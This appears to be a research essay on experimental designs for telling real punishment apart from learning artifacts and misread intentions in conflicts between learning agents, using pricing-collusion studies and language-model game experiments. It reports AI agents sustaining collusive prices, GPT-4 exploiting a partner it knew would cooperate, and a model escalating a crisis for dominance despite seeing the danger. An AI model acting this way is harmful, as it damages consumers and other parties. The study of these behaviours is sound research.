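A single long-run pattern does not rule out punishment. Two win-stay, lose-shift agents in the prisoner's dilemma reach mutual cooperation from any of the four possible previous rounds, and they punish defection on the way. Calvano and colleagues reported in 2020 that 92% of their sessions returned to the long-run prices from every state, and took this as a sign that the agents had learned to restart cooperation. But prices could return whether or not the price war was a punishment, so we can't tell from the return which it was.

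Comparing the agents' response with a simple drift back to a resting point doesn't show whether a price war is a punishment either. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, points out that Q-learning has no information about which prices are higher or lower, so two neighbouring prices can lead to very different responses. There is no reason to expect the agents to return smoothly after a small price cut, even if they are not punishing anyone.

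Values left over from early training may explain part of the initial price cut. Calvano and colleagues started every Q-value at what the price would earn against a rival choosing at random, and den Boer and colleagues calculate that the best price against such a rival is 1.58. An agent that has learned little about a state since the early, mostly random part of training will tend to charge about that much in that state. If it had been charging 1.78, its price would fall whether the deviation was a price rise or a price cut. The fall would also be larger in pairs that had reached higher prices, which would produce the correlation between apparent punishment and profit even if neither agent was punishing the other.

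Residue is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Accidental deviations late in training gave the agents some practice in these states, and the average responses were lower than 1.58.

### A scripted opponent that does punish

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also matched each trained agent with a program that played grim trigger. Both prices started at a cooperative level, and the program would have kept its price high for as long as the agent did. Within four rounds, 1,577 of the 2,048 agents undercut the program and set off a permanent price war. Across all nine scripted opponents, the average collusion index was 0.155.

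This is good evidence that the agents do not have a general habit of preserving cooperation, but weaker evidence that they ignored a threat, because their policies were frozen and they could not learn that the new opponent punished undercutting. The starting prices may also have differed from the ones they were used to.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two punishment rules by hand to test whether a Q-table is too small to hold one. One rule charged the competitive price whenever the rival's last price had been below a threshold. The other did the same but never returned to the higher price. Both rules fitted in the same 225-state table and worked as intended, so the agents could have represented a clear punishment rule, though this doesn't show that Q-learning could have found one.

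### Partners from other training runs

If each agent has learned a general rule for enforcing high prices, two agents from different training runs should be able to keep prices high together. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues paired agents from different runs, with exploration off but learning still on. The agents' share of the extra profit a cartel would earn fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time.

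Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, repeated the cross-pairing with learning turned off, in a version with 20 prices. The high prices disappeared and did not come back. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same across 2,000 random matchings of their frozen agents. The collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, which corresponds to a price drop from about 1.78 to 1.53. It fell almost as far, to 0.138, when both agents came from pairs that had settled on the same price.

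Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that high prices are a convention that belongs to the pair, whereas deterrence would be a property of each agent. The claim about high prices is convincing, but a punishment can also depend on a convention. Suppose one agent returns to a high price only after both have charged 1.47, and another only after both have charged 1.51. Each could punish and forgive a partner that used the same rule, but the two might never end a price war with each other. Agreeing on the high price would not help, because they also have to agree on which prices lead back to it.

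High prices between agents that did not train together do not prove punishment either. Eschenbaum and colleagues found that high prices could survive cross-pairing if the agents remembered only their own last price. Like Courthoud's agents, these agents could not retaliate. Their strategies transferred better because they depended less on one partner's behavior.

### Which deviations are unprofitable

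Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that the forced one-round price cut was unprofitable in 946 of the 1,024 pairs (92%). The average gain in the first round was 0.035, and the discounted losses afterwards came to 0.208.

But this calculation assumes that the agent goes back to its learned strategy after the cut. To profit from deviating, an agent could also plan its later prices. If the partner's policy is frozen, finding the best plan is an ordinary decision problem with 225 states, which Lopes de Moraes and De Losso solved exactly. The best plan raised discounted profits by 17.5% on average and by as much as 93.7%. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already playing a best response to their partner, and both agents were doing so in only one pair.

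These results do not necessarily contradict Calvano and colleagues, who reported in 2020 that both agents were playing a best response in about half of their sessions, with an average loss of 0.2%. As Lopes de Moraes and De Losso understand that calculation, it changes one move at a time and checks only the states that the agents normally visit, while a profitable plan may pass through other states. Across all states, Calvano and colleagues report an average loss of 1.8%. At a discount factor of 0.95, a gain of 1.8% in every round could add up to as much as 0.018/(1 − 0.95), or 36%, so a total of 17.5% is compatible with small losses at each step.

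Lopes de Moraes and De Losso infer that prices stay high because the agents never try the profitable deviations. Exploration has faded by then, and a single random move is not enough to discover a plan that takes several rounds. Courthoud's retrained agents support this, since they found profitable strategies on their own.

The 17.5% is still a demanding standard because it assumes complete knowledge of the partner's policy and a partner that never adapts. An agent facing a partner that kept learning might gain less, or gain only for a while.

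### Evidence that some punishment is real

In 2023, Calvano and colleagues called high prices "genuine" collusion if punishment supports them and "spurious" collusion if the agents have failed to notice that they could earn more by undercutting. They tested agents with no memory of past prices, which therefore cannot punish anyone, in a simpler market with identical products, a unit cost of 1 and a cartel price of 2. When these agents explored at random, their prices almost always fell to about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. When they instead began with very optimistic Q-values and made no random moves, they settled on much higher prices.

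Agents with a one-round memory followed the same pattern when a low discount factor gave future profits little weight. Random exploration led to competitive prices, and optimistic starting values led to high ones. As the discount factor rose, the agents that explored at random raised their prices too, until they earned more than 80% of the cartel's profits. Only randomly exploring agents with a high discount factor responded to a forced price cut with a price war.

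The best argument for genuine punishment is that agents that explored at random did not reach high prices when punishment was impossible or would not have deterred deviation. If high prices were always a failure to learn, these agents should have reached them too. Calvano and colleagues identified a weakness in this argument in their earlier paper, where profits rose slightly again at the lowest discount factors. They think this happened because the discount factor also changes how quickly new information replaces old. Lower prices among impatient agents could therefore come partly from a difference in learning.

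The two sets of results are easier to reconcile if deterrence can be partial. The agents' responses make a one-round price cut unprofitable but leave a longer plan profitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept this and call the deterrence incomplete.

Their own results cover only small lookup tables in one market, with one set of 15 prices and one discount factor. Unlike Calvano and colleagues, they trained for a fixed two million rounds and restarted the game every 10,000. When they retrained five pairs under the original conditions, all the main results held, but the gain from the best deviation fell to 10.4%. That figure is uncertain with only five pairs, but the drop suggests that longer training makes the strategies harder to exploit.

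More advanced agents may behave differently. Frick used neural networks that can choose any price in a range and learn about similar prices at the same time. They could reach stable high prices in about 50,000 rounds rather than about a million. This partly answers an objection in the 2026 version of *Artificial Collusion*, that Q-learners reach collusive equilibria too slowly for a firm to benefit. In 36% of Frick's simulations, learned punishments made a one-round deviation unprofitable. In the rest, deviating usually gained only hundredths of a percent. But Frick tested only one-round deviations, so a longer plan might have gained more, as it did against the Q-learners.

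Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, compared the full path of prices after a forced price cut between trained and untrained Q-learners. When both firms changed prices simultaneously, the trained agents' responses formed a clearly separate group, so training had produced a recognisable pattern. When the firms changed prices at independent random times and knew only the rival's average price since their own last change, the trained responses were hard to tell from untrained ones. The pattern remained under random timing if each firm could see its rival's current price. Conjeaud and colleagues forced only price cuts, so they can't tell whether the agents learned to punish undercutting or to respond to any price change.

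### From price wars to conflict

Forcing one agent to deviate in a conciliatory way is also useful in experiments on conflict. In a misperception spiral, the other agent should not respond to a friendly act as it would to a hostile one. If it does, it may be reacting to any unexpected move, or it may have taken the concession for weakness, as an aggressor does in the deterrence model. The result is therefore evidence against a spiral, but it does not establish that the hostility is a learning artifact.

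Random policies are a useful comparison in any game with few states because they show how often a pattern appears without learning. Cross-pairing can also be used here, but with two hostile agents it would test whether their hostility, rather than their cooperation, depends on a particular partner.

The profit calculations are less useful for explaining conflict, because they test whether a response deters undercutting. Two states could be caught in a misperception spiral, fighting because they misread each other, even if their responses deter nothing. The firms in Green and Porter's cartel, by contrast, deter cheating without misjudging anyone.

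None of these pricing experiments tests whether firms misread their rivals' intentions. Every firm always aims to maximise its own profit, and the Q-learners don't estimate their rivals' aims.

Calvano and colleagues suggested in 2020 that price cuts would be ambiguous in a pricing game where each firm's costs changed without the other's knowledge. A cut could mean either that the firm's costs had fallen or that it was breaking the tacit agreement. Its rival would have to work out which, and could start a price war over a cut that only reflected lower costs.

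## Tests that separate learning artifacts from misread intentions

An experimenter who suspects a misperception spiral has to rule out the learning artifacts and then show that the hostility depends on a mistaken belief. It makes sense to start with the artifacts, because those tests take fewer resources and also work on agents that cannot take in information about a partner's aims.

A test must also establish that retaliation occurred. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), pairs of language models chose in each period between attacking and doing nothing, and an attack by either side ended the game. Of 80 games, 65% ended in an attack, but on average only 0.02 peaceful periods came before it, so all but about one of these 52 attacks came in the first period. The agents may have attacked out of fear or greed, but those first-period attacks were not a response to anything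 the other agent had done. The 65% attack rate alone could easily be mistaken for the result of mounting suspicion.

### Logging the random actions

For every move, the log should record the action the agent intended, the action it took, whether that action was exploratory, and how probable it was. The experimenter can then check whether hostile runs start more often after exploratory defections than at comparable moments without one.

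A run of defections should start with the partner's first intended defection. An exploratory defection is itself a hostile act, so counting it as the start would guarantee a positive result. The comparison moments should have the same recent history and come from the same stage of training, because exploration and conflict may both be more common early in training.

Epsilon-greedy exploration makes it easier to compare the partner's next move after random defection (D) and after random cooperation (C). An exploring agent is equally likely to pick either, whatever has happened before, so the comparison amounts to a small randomised experiment. Under softmax exploration, random defections cluster in some states, so the experimenter has to compare moments at which the logged probability of defecting was the same.

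Without such a log, the trace allows only a rough check. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes groups of four language-model agents that contributed to a common pool for ten rounds and could punish each other. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it dealt in the next was between −0.13 and +0.12 for every model size. That suggests little retaliation, although the correlation could also be near zero if agents retaliated two rounds later, or if some retaliated while others backed down.

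### Exploration and learning as separate switches

The next step is to run four copies of each trained pair, one for each combination of exploration on or off and learning on or off. Echoes require exploration but not learning, while chasing cycles require learning but usually not exploration. Strategy switching, in which a few accidents reverse an agent's value estimates, requires both, and alternation requires neither.

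Each copy should start from mutual cooperation. If the experimenter switches off exploration while two tit-for-tat agents are in the middle of an echo, they will keep alternating forever, which would wrongly suggest that exploration had nothing to do with the conflict.

Experimenters should freeze the learned policies at several different points in training. The raider in the 800-update cycle raids on 90% of days if its policy is frozen at update 0 and on 10% of days if it is frozen at update 400, so either frozen policy alone would misrepresent how hostile the raider is.

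Switching off exploration can also change behaviour in unwanted ways. HolmesParker, Taylor and colleagues (2014), in *CLEANing the Reward*, trained agents whose joint reward depended on the sum of their actions. When the agents stopped exploring after 1,000 episodes, their performance fell, because each had learned to do well among partners that sometimes acted at random, and its partners no longer did.

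### Exploration that the partner never sees

HolmesParker and colleagues proposed a way to keep exploration but hide it from the other agents, which they call CLEAN rewards (Coordinated Learning without Exploratory Action Noise). *Feature Selection as a Multiagent Coordination Problem* (2016) sets out the procedure:

1. Every agent takes the action it currently considers best, with no random moves.
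2. All agents receive the same group reward, G(a), where a is the list of their actions.
3. Each agent i privately picks an alternative action cᵢ and calculates what the group would have received if it had taken that action while the others did the same as before.
4. It learns from the difference, Cᵢ = G(a with aᵢ replaced by cᵢ) − G(a).

HolmesParker and colleagues report that their method performed five times as well with 1,000 agents as the next best method, which also rewarded each agent for its own contribution but left exploration visible to the other agents.

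In an experiment on conflict, it is useful to test hiding exploration from an agent's partners, as well as turning it on or off. If hostility disappears when exploration is hidden, the partners must have been reacting to the random acts they saw. If it disappears only when exploration stops, the cause is more likely something the agents learned by exploring.

CLEAN rewards do not transfer directly to the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They require each agent to know the formula for G, and they assume that all agents share one reward. An agent that calculated its own reward this way would find that defecting against a cooperator earns 5 − 3 = 2 more, but the calculation would leave out the punishment in the following round. An experimenter could instead let the agent explore in a private copy of the game, against a frozen copy of its partner, for enough rounds to include the partner's response,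 but this takes far more computation.

### Hostile, friendly and neutral deviations

Forcing an agent to deviate while policies are frozen shows what its partner responds to. A hostile deviation replaces cooperation with defection. A friendly one replaces defection with cooperation, so in a two-action game the experimenter has to make it during a run of defection. For a neutral one, the program can overwrite the agent's move with the move it was already going to make. If this changes the agents' behavior, the intervention itself is disturbing them. In games with more actions, a neutral deviation can also be an unexpected act that does not reduce the partner's reward.

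Friendly deviations matter as a test because some pricing agents cut their prices even after a rival raises its own. In this pattern, which we can call *undirected return*, any disturbance sets off a hostile phase before the agents go back to their old behaviour.

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) tests how a language-model agent responds to a hostile and then a friendly deviation. Two agents choose quantities x₁ and x₂, and agent 1's profit is highest where 15 − 2x₁ − x₂ = 0. Their joint profit is highest when each chooses 3.75. When the experimenters forced agent 2 up to 5.625, agent 1 chose 5.0, although about 4.69 would have maximized its own profit. When they forced agent 2 down to 2.5, agent 1 returned to 3.75, although 6.25 would have maximized its own profit. Agent 1 was therefore harsher than its own profit required after the hostile deviation and gentler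 after the friendly one.

The paper attributes the harsh reply to broken trust, but its equations are not independent evidence of what the agent thought. They describe the reply by setting trust to zero and calculating the strength of the punishment from the quantity the agent chose. A tit-for-tat rule would have moved in the same directions.

### Learning rates and replays

If the cycle comes from policies adapting to each other, halving the learning rate should make it take about twice as many rounds, since the period of a small orbit is inversely proportional to the learning rate. The period of an echo between agents that keep their strategies should not change. Strategy switching should become rarer, but it happens at irregular intervals, so the experimenter needs to check the distribution of times between conflicts as well as the average.

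An experimenter can trace a conflict to a single act by rerunning the match with the same random numbers and one action changed. Any later difference must come from that change. In the sixteen-round example with two win-stay, lose-shift agents, B defects by accident in rounds 1 and 5. Changing either defection to cooperation removes A's defections in rounds 8, 11 and 14, so both accidents were necessary and neither was the sole cause.

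The program must assign each random number to a particular agent and round in advance. Otherwise, an altered action can change how many numbers an agent uses, and later play can then differ for a reason unrelated to the game. Commercial language models may not give identical answers even with the same seed, so the experimenter should first rerun some unaltered matches and measure how often they diverge.

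Only the first few rounds after the alteration are informative. If learning is chaotic, as in some of Geng and colleagues' games, the two runs would later differ whether or not either agent had retaliated.

### Strangers and scripted partners

Cross-pairing shows whether hostility depends on a particular partner, but the experimenter must decide whether to tell the agents that their partners will change. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, compared games against a fixed partner with games in which an agent knew that its opponent would change from round to round. When opponents changed, people cooperated in 28.5% of rounds on average, while several models cooperated in more than 80%.

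An agent that knows it will not meet its partner again has no reason to reward or punish that partner. An announced replacement therefore changes the agent's incentives as well as its partner. To separate the two effects, an experimenter can replace the partner without announcing it in some matches and announce a replacement without making one in others.

Scripted partners let researchers test every agent against the same strategies. Affonso used 13 such partners, including one that copies the agent's last move and another that does the opposite. A reciprocating agent should have very different histories with these two, while an agent that alternates regardless of its partner should behave the same way with both.

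Switching an agent's partner to peaceful play halfway through a test shows how long the agent stays hostile without new provocation. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, 2025) reports similar tests in which language models responded to a change of strategy within a few rounds. If agents like these keep fighting a peaceful partner for fifty rounds, slow learning is unlikely to be the reason.

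### Changing only what the agent knows

None of these tests shows that an agent misread its partner. To show that, the experimenter has to hold the history and payoffs fixed and change only what the agent is told about its partner's aims or about whether a particular act was deliberate. If the agent's hostility depends on a false belief, correcting that belief should reduce the hostility.

In an early example, *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-4 play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0. Its scripted partner defected in the first round and cooperated in every later round. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again, and rewording the prompt made little difference. But when the prompt said the other player could sometimes make mistakes, GPT-4 started cooperating again, in round 3 according to the 2023 version of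 the paper.

This fits the idea that GPT-4 mistook an accident for a sign of bad intentions, but another result complicates it. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 that its partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds. This earned it 10 points instead of 8 in each of the last nine. Knowing what the partner would do didn't make GPT-4 forgiving, and some of its apparent grudge may have been exploitation.

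An agent that attacks out of fear should become less hostile when it learns that its partner is harmless, while one that attacks out of greed may become more hostile because it can now attack safely. Telling an agent that its partner is harmless can therefore help distinguish fear from greed, which the agent's moves alone can't do.

The sentence about mistakes was also quite vague, because it described players in general rather than the defection in round 1. GPT-4 could have taken it as a hint that the experimenters expected forgiveness. Tirapongprasert and colleagues gave their agents a similar warning, but the silent payoff-maximisers still rarely returned to cooperation after mutual defection.

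A better design is to disclose the intention behind a specific act, as Rand and colleagues did with human subjects. When the returns to cooperation were low, subjects cooperated in 60% of cases if intentions were visible and 32% if they were hidden. When the returns were high, the figures were 75% and 59%. When a partner's intended and actual moves differed, the subject's next move matched the intention 82% of the time.

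Making intentions visible also changed the incentives in that experiment. An experimenter with software agents can avoid this by copying a match just after an accidental defection, telling only the injured agent what its partner had intended, and recording only the injured agent's next move. Neither agent could have planned for the disclosure, so it cannot have changed their earlier play.

The information should come from the experimenter, because partners may lie. Arechar and colleagues found that most people who reported their own intended moves lied at least occasionally.

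### Apologies and other recent versions

Several experiments from 2026 come close to this design. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) told pairs of identical language models how the previous round of a prisoner's dilemma had supposedly gone. Both agents then decided whether to apologise, saw each other's decision, and chose their next move. Because the experimenters chose what to report about the previous round, every model responded to the same history.

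The apologies did not reliably predict the agents' later moves. Claude Opus 4.8 apologised even after mutual cooperation. Mistral Large 3 apologised after its partner had exploited it, then kept defecting even when its partner cooperated. In a version where agents could offer compensation by taking over some of the partner's penalty, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached mutual cooperation after one of them had defected alone and compensated the other. But the experiment ended after the next move, and the compensation never affected a later payoff.

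In most conditions the agents chose whether to apologise, so those that did may have been about to cooperate anyway. Ufeoshi and colleagues avoided this problem in one condition by specifying every combination of moves and apologies in the previous round. Comparing agents with the same history of moves but different apologies isolates the effect of the apology, though an apology doesn't prove that an act was accidental. Each condition had ten repetitions, so even if all ten ended in cooperation, the true rate could be as low as 69%.

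*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) uses short descriptions of past play. In one, the partner defected in the latest round. In two others, it defected earlier and has since either apologised or cooperated twice. The timing of the defection changes along with the apology, so a difference between the descriptions could come from either.

Offering agents a message channel can affect their behavior before they read any messages. With public messages, the share of Chupilkin's games that ended in an attack fell from 65% to 42.5%. But agents could read a message only in the period after it was sent, and nearly all the attacks still came in the first period. Most of the reduction must therefore have come from the prompt's description of the channel or from the agents' expectation of being able to talk. Every disclosure experiment needs a control with the same channel but only irrelevant content.

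Asking the agents what they believe does not replace disclosure. In Payne's simulated crises, Claude once wrote that both sides might be misreading defensive preparations, and de-escalated. On another occasion it recognised "an extremely dangerous escalatory spiral" but escalated massively anyway, seeking dominance. Asking can also change behaviour. Akata and colleagues improved GPT-4's coordination just by having it predict the other player's move first. It is safer to question a copy of the agent and then end that copy's match.

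### Predicted results

The tables list what each explanation predicts. The predictions for echoes assume two agents that play tit-for-tat, and those for undirected returns assume frozen agents like the ones in the pricing audit.

| Explanation | Hostile runs follow random actions | Exploration off, learning on | Exploration on, learning off | Learning rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echo | Yes, in the next round | No new echoes | Continues | No change |
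| Strategy switching | Yes, after several close together | Mostly stops | Current strategies persist | Switches become rarer |
| Chasing cycle | No | Continues, often with wider swings | Stops | Period doubles |
| Alternation | No | Continues | Continues | No change |
| Undirected return | Yes, after hostile and friendly ones | No new price wars | Continues | No change |
| Misperception spiral | Often | Fewer conflicts start | Depends on where the agent stores its beliefs | Depends on where the agent stores its beliefs |

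| Explanation | Reply to a forced hostile act | Reply to a forced friendly act | With a stranger | After learning that a hostile act was accidental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echo | Hostile | Friendly | Continues if the stranger also reciprocates | No change |
| Strategy switching | Depends on the frozen strategy | Depends on the frozen strategy | Depends on both strategies | No change |
| Chasing cycle | No immediate reply | No immediate reply | Hostile acts at a fixed rate | No change |
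| Alternation | Next move unchanged | Next move unchanged, or hostile | Continues if the stranger also alternates | No change |
| Undirected return | Hostile | Hostile | Old prices do not return | No change |
| Misperception spiral | Hostile | Less hostile | Continues if the agent distrusts everyone | Less hostile |

One exception is the oscillation that Goll and colleagues found, which depends on softmax exploration and so might end when exploration stops. Checking the phase of an alternation, meaning whether the agents switch in step, can identify it more quickly than any of these interventions. The last test is unnecessary for an ordinary Q-learner, because its update rule does not depend on intentions.

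If a disclosure doesn't change the agents' behavior, that doesn't prove the conflict is a learning artifact. The firms in Green and Porter's cartel model, for example, start price wars without misjudging anyone. Agents whose aims really conflict may also keep fighting after learning that one attack was an accident.

### A worked example

Suppose 40 pairs of language-model agents, each trained separately by reinforcement learning, play 50-round matches with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Exploration at ε = 0.1 flips 5% of their intended moves. Unknown to the experimenter, the trained agents intend to defect after 80% of their partner's defections and after 2% of its cooperative moves. The share of moves that the agents intended as defections is:

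| | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| **Exploration on** | 19% | 18% |
| **Exploration off** | 9% | 8% |

Exploration adds 10 percentage points and learning adds 1, so a chasing cycle can't be the main cause. In the log, partners intend to defect after 80% of randomly chosen defections and 2% of randomly chosen cooperative moves, so hostile acts provoke retaliation. When the experimenter forces an agent to cooperate during a hostile run, the partner intends to cooperate next in 98% of cases, which rules out alternation and undirected returns.

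An echo and a misperception spiral remain. The quick forgiveness fits an echo better, but an agent might also revise its opinion of its partner after every move. The experimenter therefore copies matches just after an accidental defection and adds one sentence for the injured agent:

| Added sentence | Injured agent intends to defect next |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| An irrelevant sentence of similar length | 78% |
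| "Your partner chose this move deliberately" (false) | 82% |
| "Your partner intended to cooperate" (true) | 35% |

The true sentence lowers retaliation by 43 points compared with the irrelevant one. The false sentence hardly raises it, which suggests that the agents were already treating accidents as deliberate.

If the injured agent is truthfully told after every accident in a match that the defection was accidental, intended defections fall from 18% to 12%. Removing exploration altogether lowers them to 8%, so correcting the agents' mistakes about accidents removes about three fifths of the intended defections that exploration had added. The rest are punishment for acts that the agents know to be accidental.

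Calling this a misperception spiral would still be premature, because the agents misjudged whether an act was deliberate, whereas the spiral model is about misjudged aims. To test for such a spiral, the experimenter would need further versions in which the added sentence truthfully describes the partner's goal, for example that the partner was trained to avoid losses and gains nothing extra from exploiting anyone.

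### How many runs are needed

The independent unit is the trained pair, not the round or the match. If the same pairs play both versions, the number of pairs needed is roughly

n = 7.85 (s/d)²,

where d is the smallest difference worth detecting and s is the standard deviation of that difference across pairs. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If d is 15 percentage points and s is 30, n is 32, so 40 pairs leave a reasonable margin. If each version used different pairs, and retaliation rates varied between pairs with a standard deviation of 30, each version would need 63 pairs.

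Running more rounds with the same pair of agents cannot replace testing more pairs, because even an endless match would show only how that pair behaves. Successive rounds can also be strongly correlated. When two tit-for-tat agents' moves flip 2.5% of the time, 1,000 rounds determine average cooperation only about as precisely as 26 independent rounds would.

Language models can vary even more between runs. *The Memory Curse* reports three runs for each setting. In one game, with 40 rounds of visible history, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated 34.2% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 46.6 points. That spread means one run probably cooperated almost throughout while the other two hardly cooperated at all. With this much variation, detecting a 15-point difference between two separate groups would take about 150 runs per group.

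The experimenter should also name the main comparison in advance, because a protocol with seven or eight tests will often produce a significant result by chance.

### Robustness audits of language-model simulations

Agents may behave differently under two prompts because of the prompts' wording rather than their meaning. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in which pairs of GPT-5.2 agents were told to act strategically and maximise their payoffs. The agents cooperated in 98.2% of rounds when the instruction was a plain paragraph, but in only 23.0% when it was a descriptive list with matching content. Each version had 30 runs, paired by random seed, and the 95% interval for the difference was 62.0 to 88.3 percentage points.

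They tried three formats of this instruction with each of four models, and also varied the description of the game and the presentation of earlier rounds. The largest differences in cooperation between any two versions were:

| Model | Format of the instruction | Description of the game | Presentation of earlier rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.2 points | 19.3 | 6.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.7 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
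| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7.7 | 8.8 | 1.0 |

A disclosure also changes the prompt, and the 43-point effect in the worked example is smaller than the effect of format on GPT-5.2. The irrelevant sentence controls for extra text, but not for the particular words. The experimenter should write several versions of each sentence, test each version in different positions and layouts, and check that the effect keeps the same direction.

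Interaction can magnify such differences. Changing from paragraph to list moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27.1 points against four scripted partners, and by 75.2 points when two copies played each other. Two of the other models were also more sensitive when playing themselves, but DeepSeek was slightly less so. A modest difference in individual behaviour can therefore determine whether two agents end up in peace or conflict, so it helps to measure the effect of a disclosure on a single reply before measuring it over a whole match.

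Ye and colleagues propose that researchers classify each finding as robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation or inconclusive. An earlier paper by the same group, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), argues that stronger claims need stronger audits. A study that only suggests a possible pattern needs modest checks, but researchers who explain why a pattern occurs should also vary how they specify the agents, their memory, the rules of interaction, the environment and the measurements. The claim that agents fought because they misread each other is an explanation of this kind, so it needs the more demanding audit.

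Even when a sentence has a robust effect on an agent's behaviour, the cause may be role-play rather than a changed expectation about its partner. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that language models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. An agent that reads "your partner wants only to be safe" may start acting like a peaceful neighbour without expecting its partner to act differently. One check is to ask separate copies of the agent to predict the partner's next move. If the sentence changes the agent's actions but not its predictions, role-play becomes the more likely explanation.

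### What freezing can hide

Freezing an agent's weights also stops it from revising any beliefs stored in them. Suppose two agents update their networks after every match, and each gradually learns to expect attacks from the other. If the experimenter freezes both, the escalation stops, just as it would if the agents were only chasing each other's policy changes. The experimenter could then mistake a real misperception spiral for a learning artifact.

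An experimenter can distinguish learning artifacts from misread intentions by leaving learning on and giving the agents accurate information about each other's aims throughout training. This should weaken a retaliation cycle caused by misread intentions, if the agents can use the information, but not a cycle between agents that already respond to each other's exact policies. If the agents have a separate component for predicting their partner, the experimenter can also freeze the component that chooses actions and let the predictions keep changing.

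Language models can still adapt within a conversation when their weights are fixed. In *The Memory Curse*, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92.1% of prisoner's dilemma rounds when given the last two rounds of history, but in only 20.6% when given the last 80, with the same weights in both cases. A test that turns learning off for such agents therefore also has to control the history they are given.

In the same paper, the experimenters took a trust game with 80 visible rounds and replaced the oldest 78 with invented records of mutual cooperation, keeping the prompt the same length. Cooperation rose substantially in all five models tested, so the content of the history had been keeping it low.

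With a long history, words such as "trust" and "sustain" were rarer in the models' written reasoning than with a short one, while words such as "betray" and "risk" were about as frequent. Word counts are a crude measure of belief, but these suggest that the agents lost interest in future cooperation more than they became suspicious of each other. Replacing the history also removes real evidence about the partner, so it can't show by itself whether the agents had interpreted that evidence correctly.

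Switching off exploration has a more practical drawback, because many deployed agents will keep exploring. In the worked example, the agents intended to defect in 18% of their moves with exploration and 8% without it, so a safety test without exploration would have missed more than half of the intended defections. Those defections do a partner the same harm whether or not they result from a misreading.
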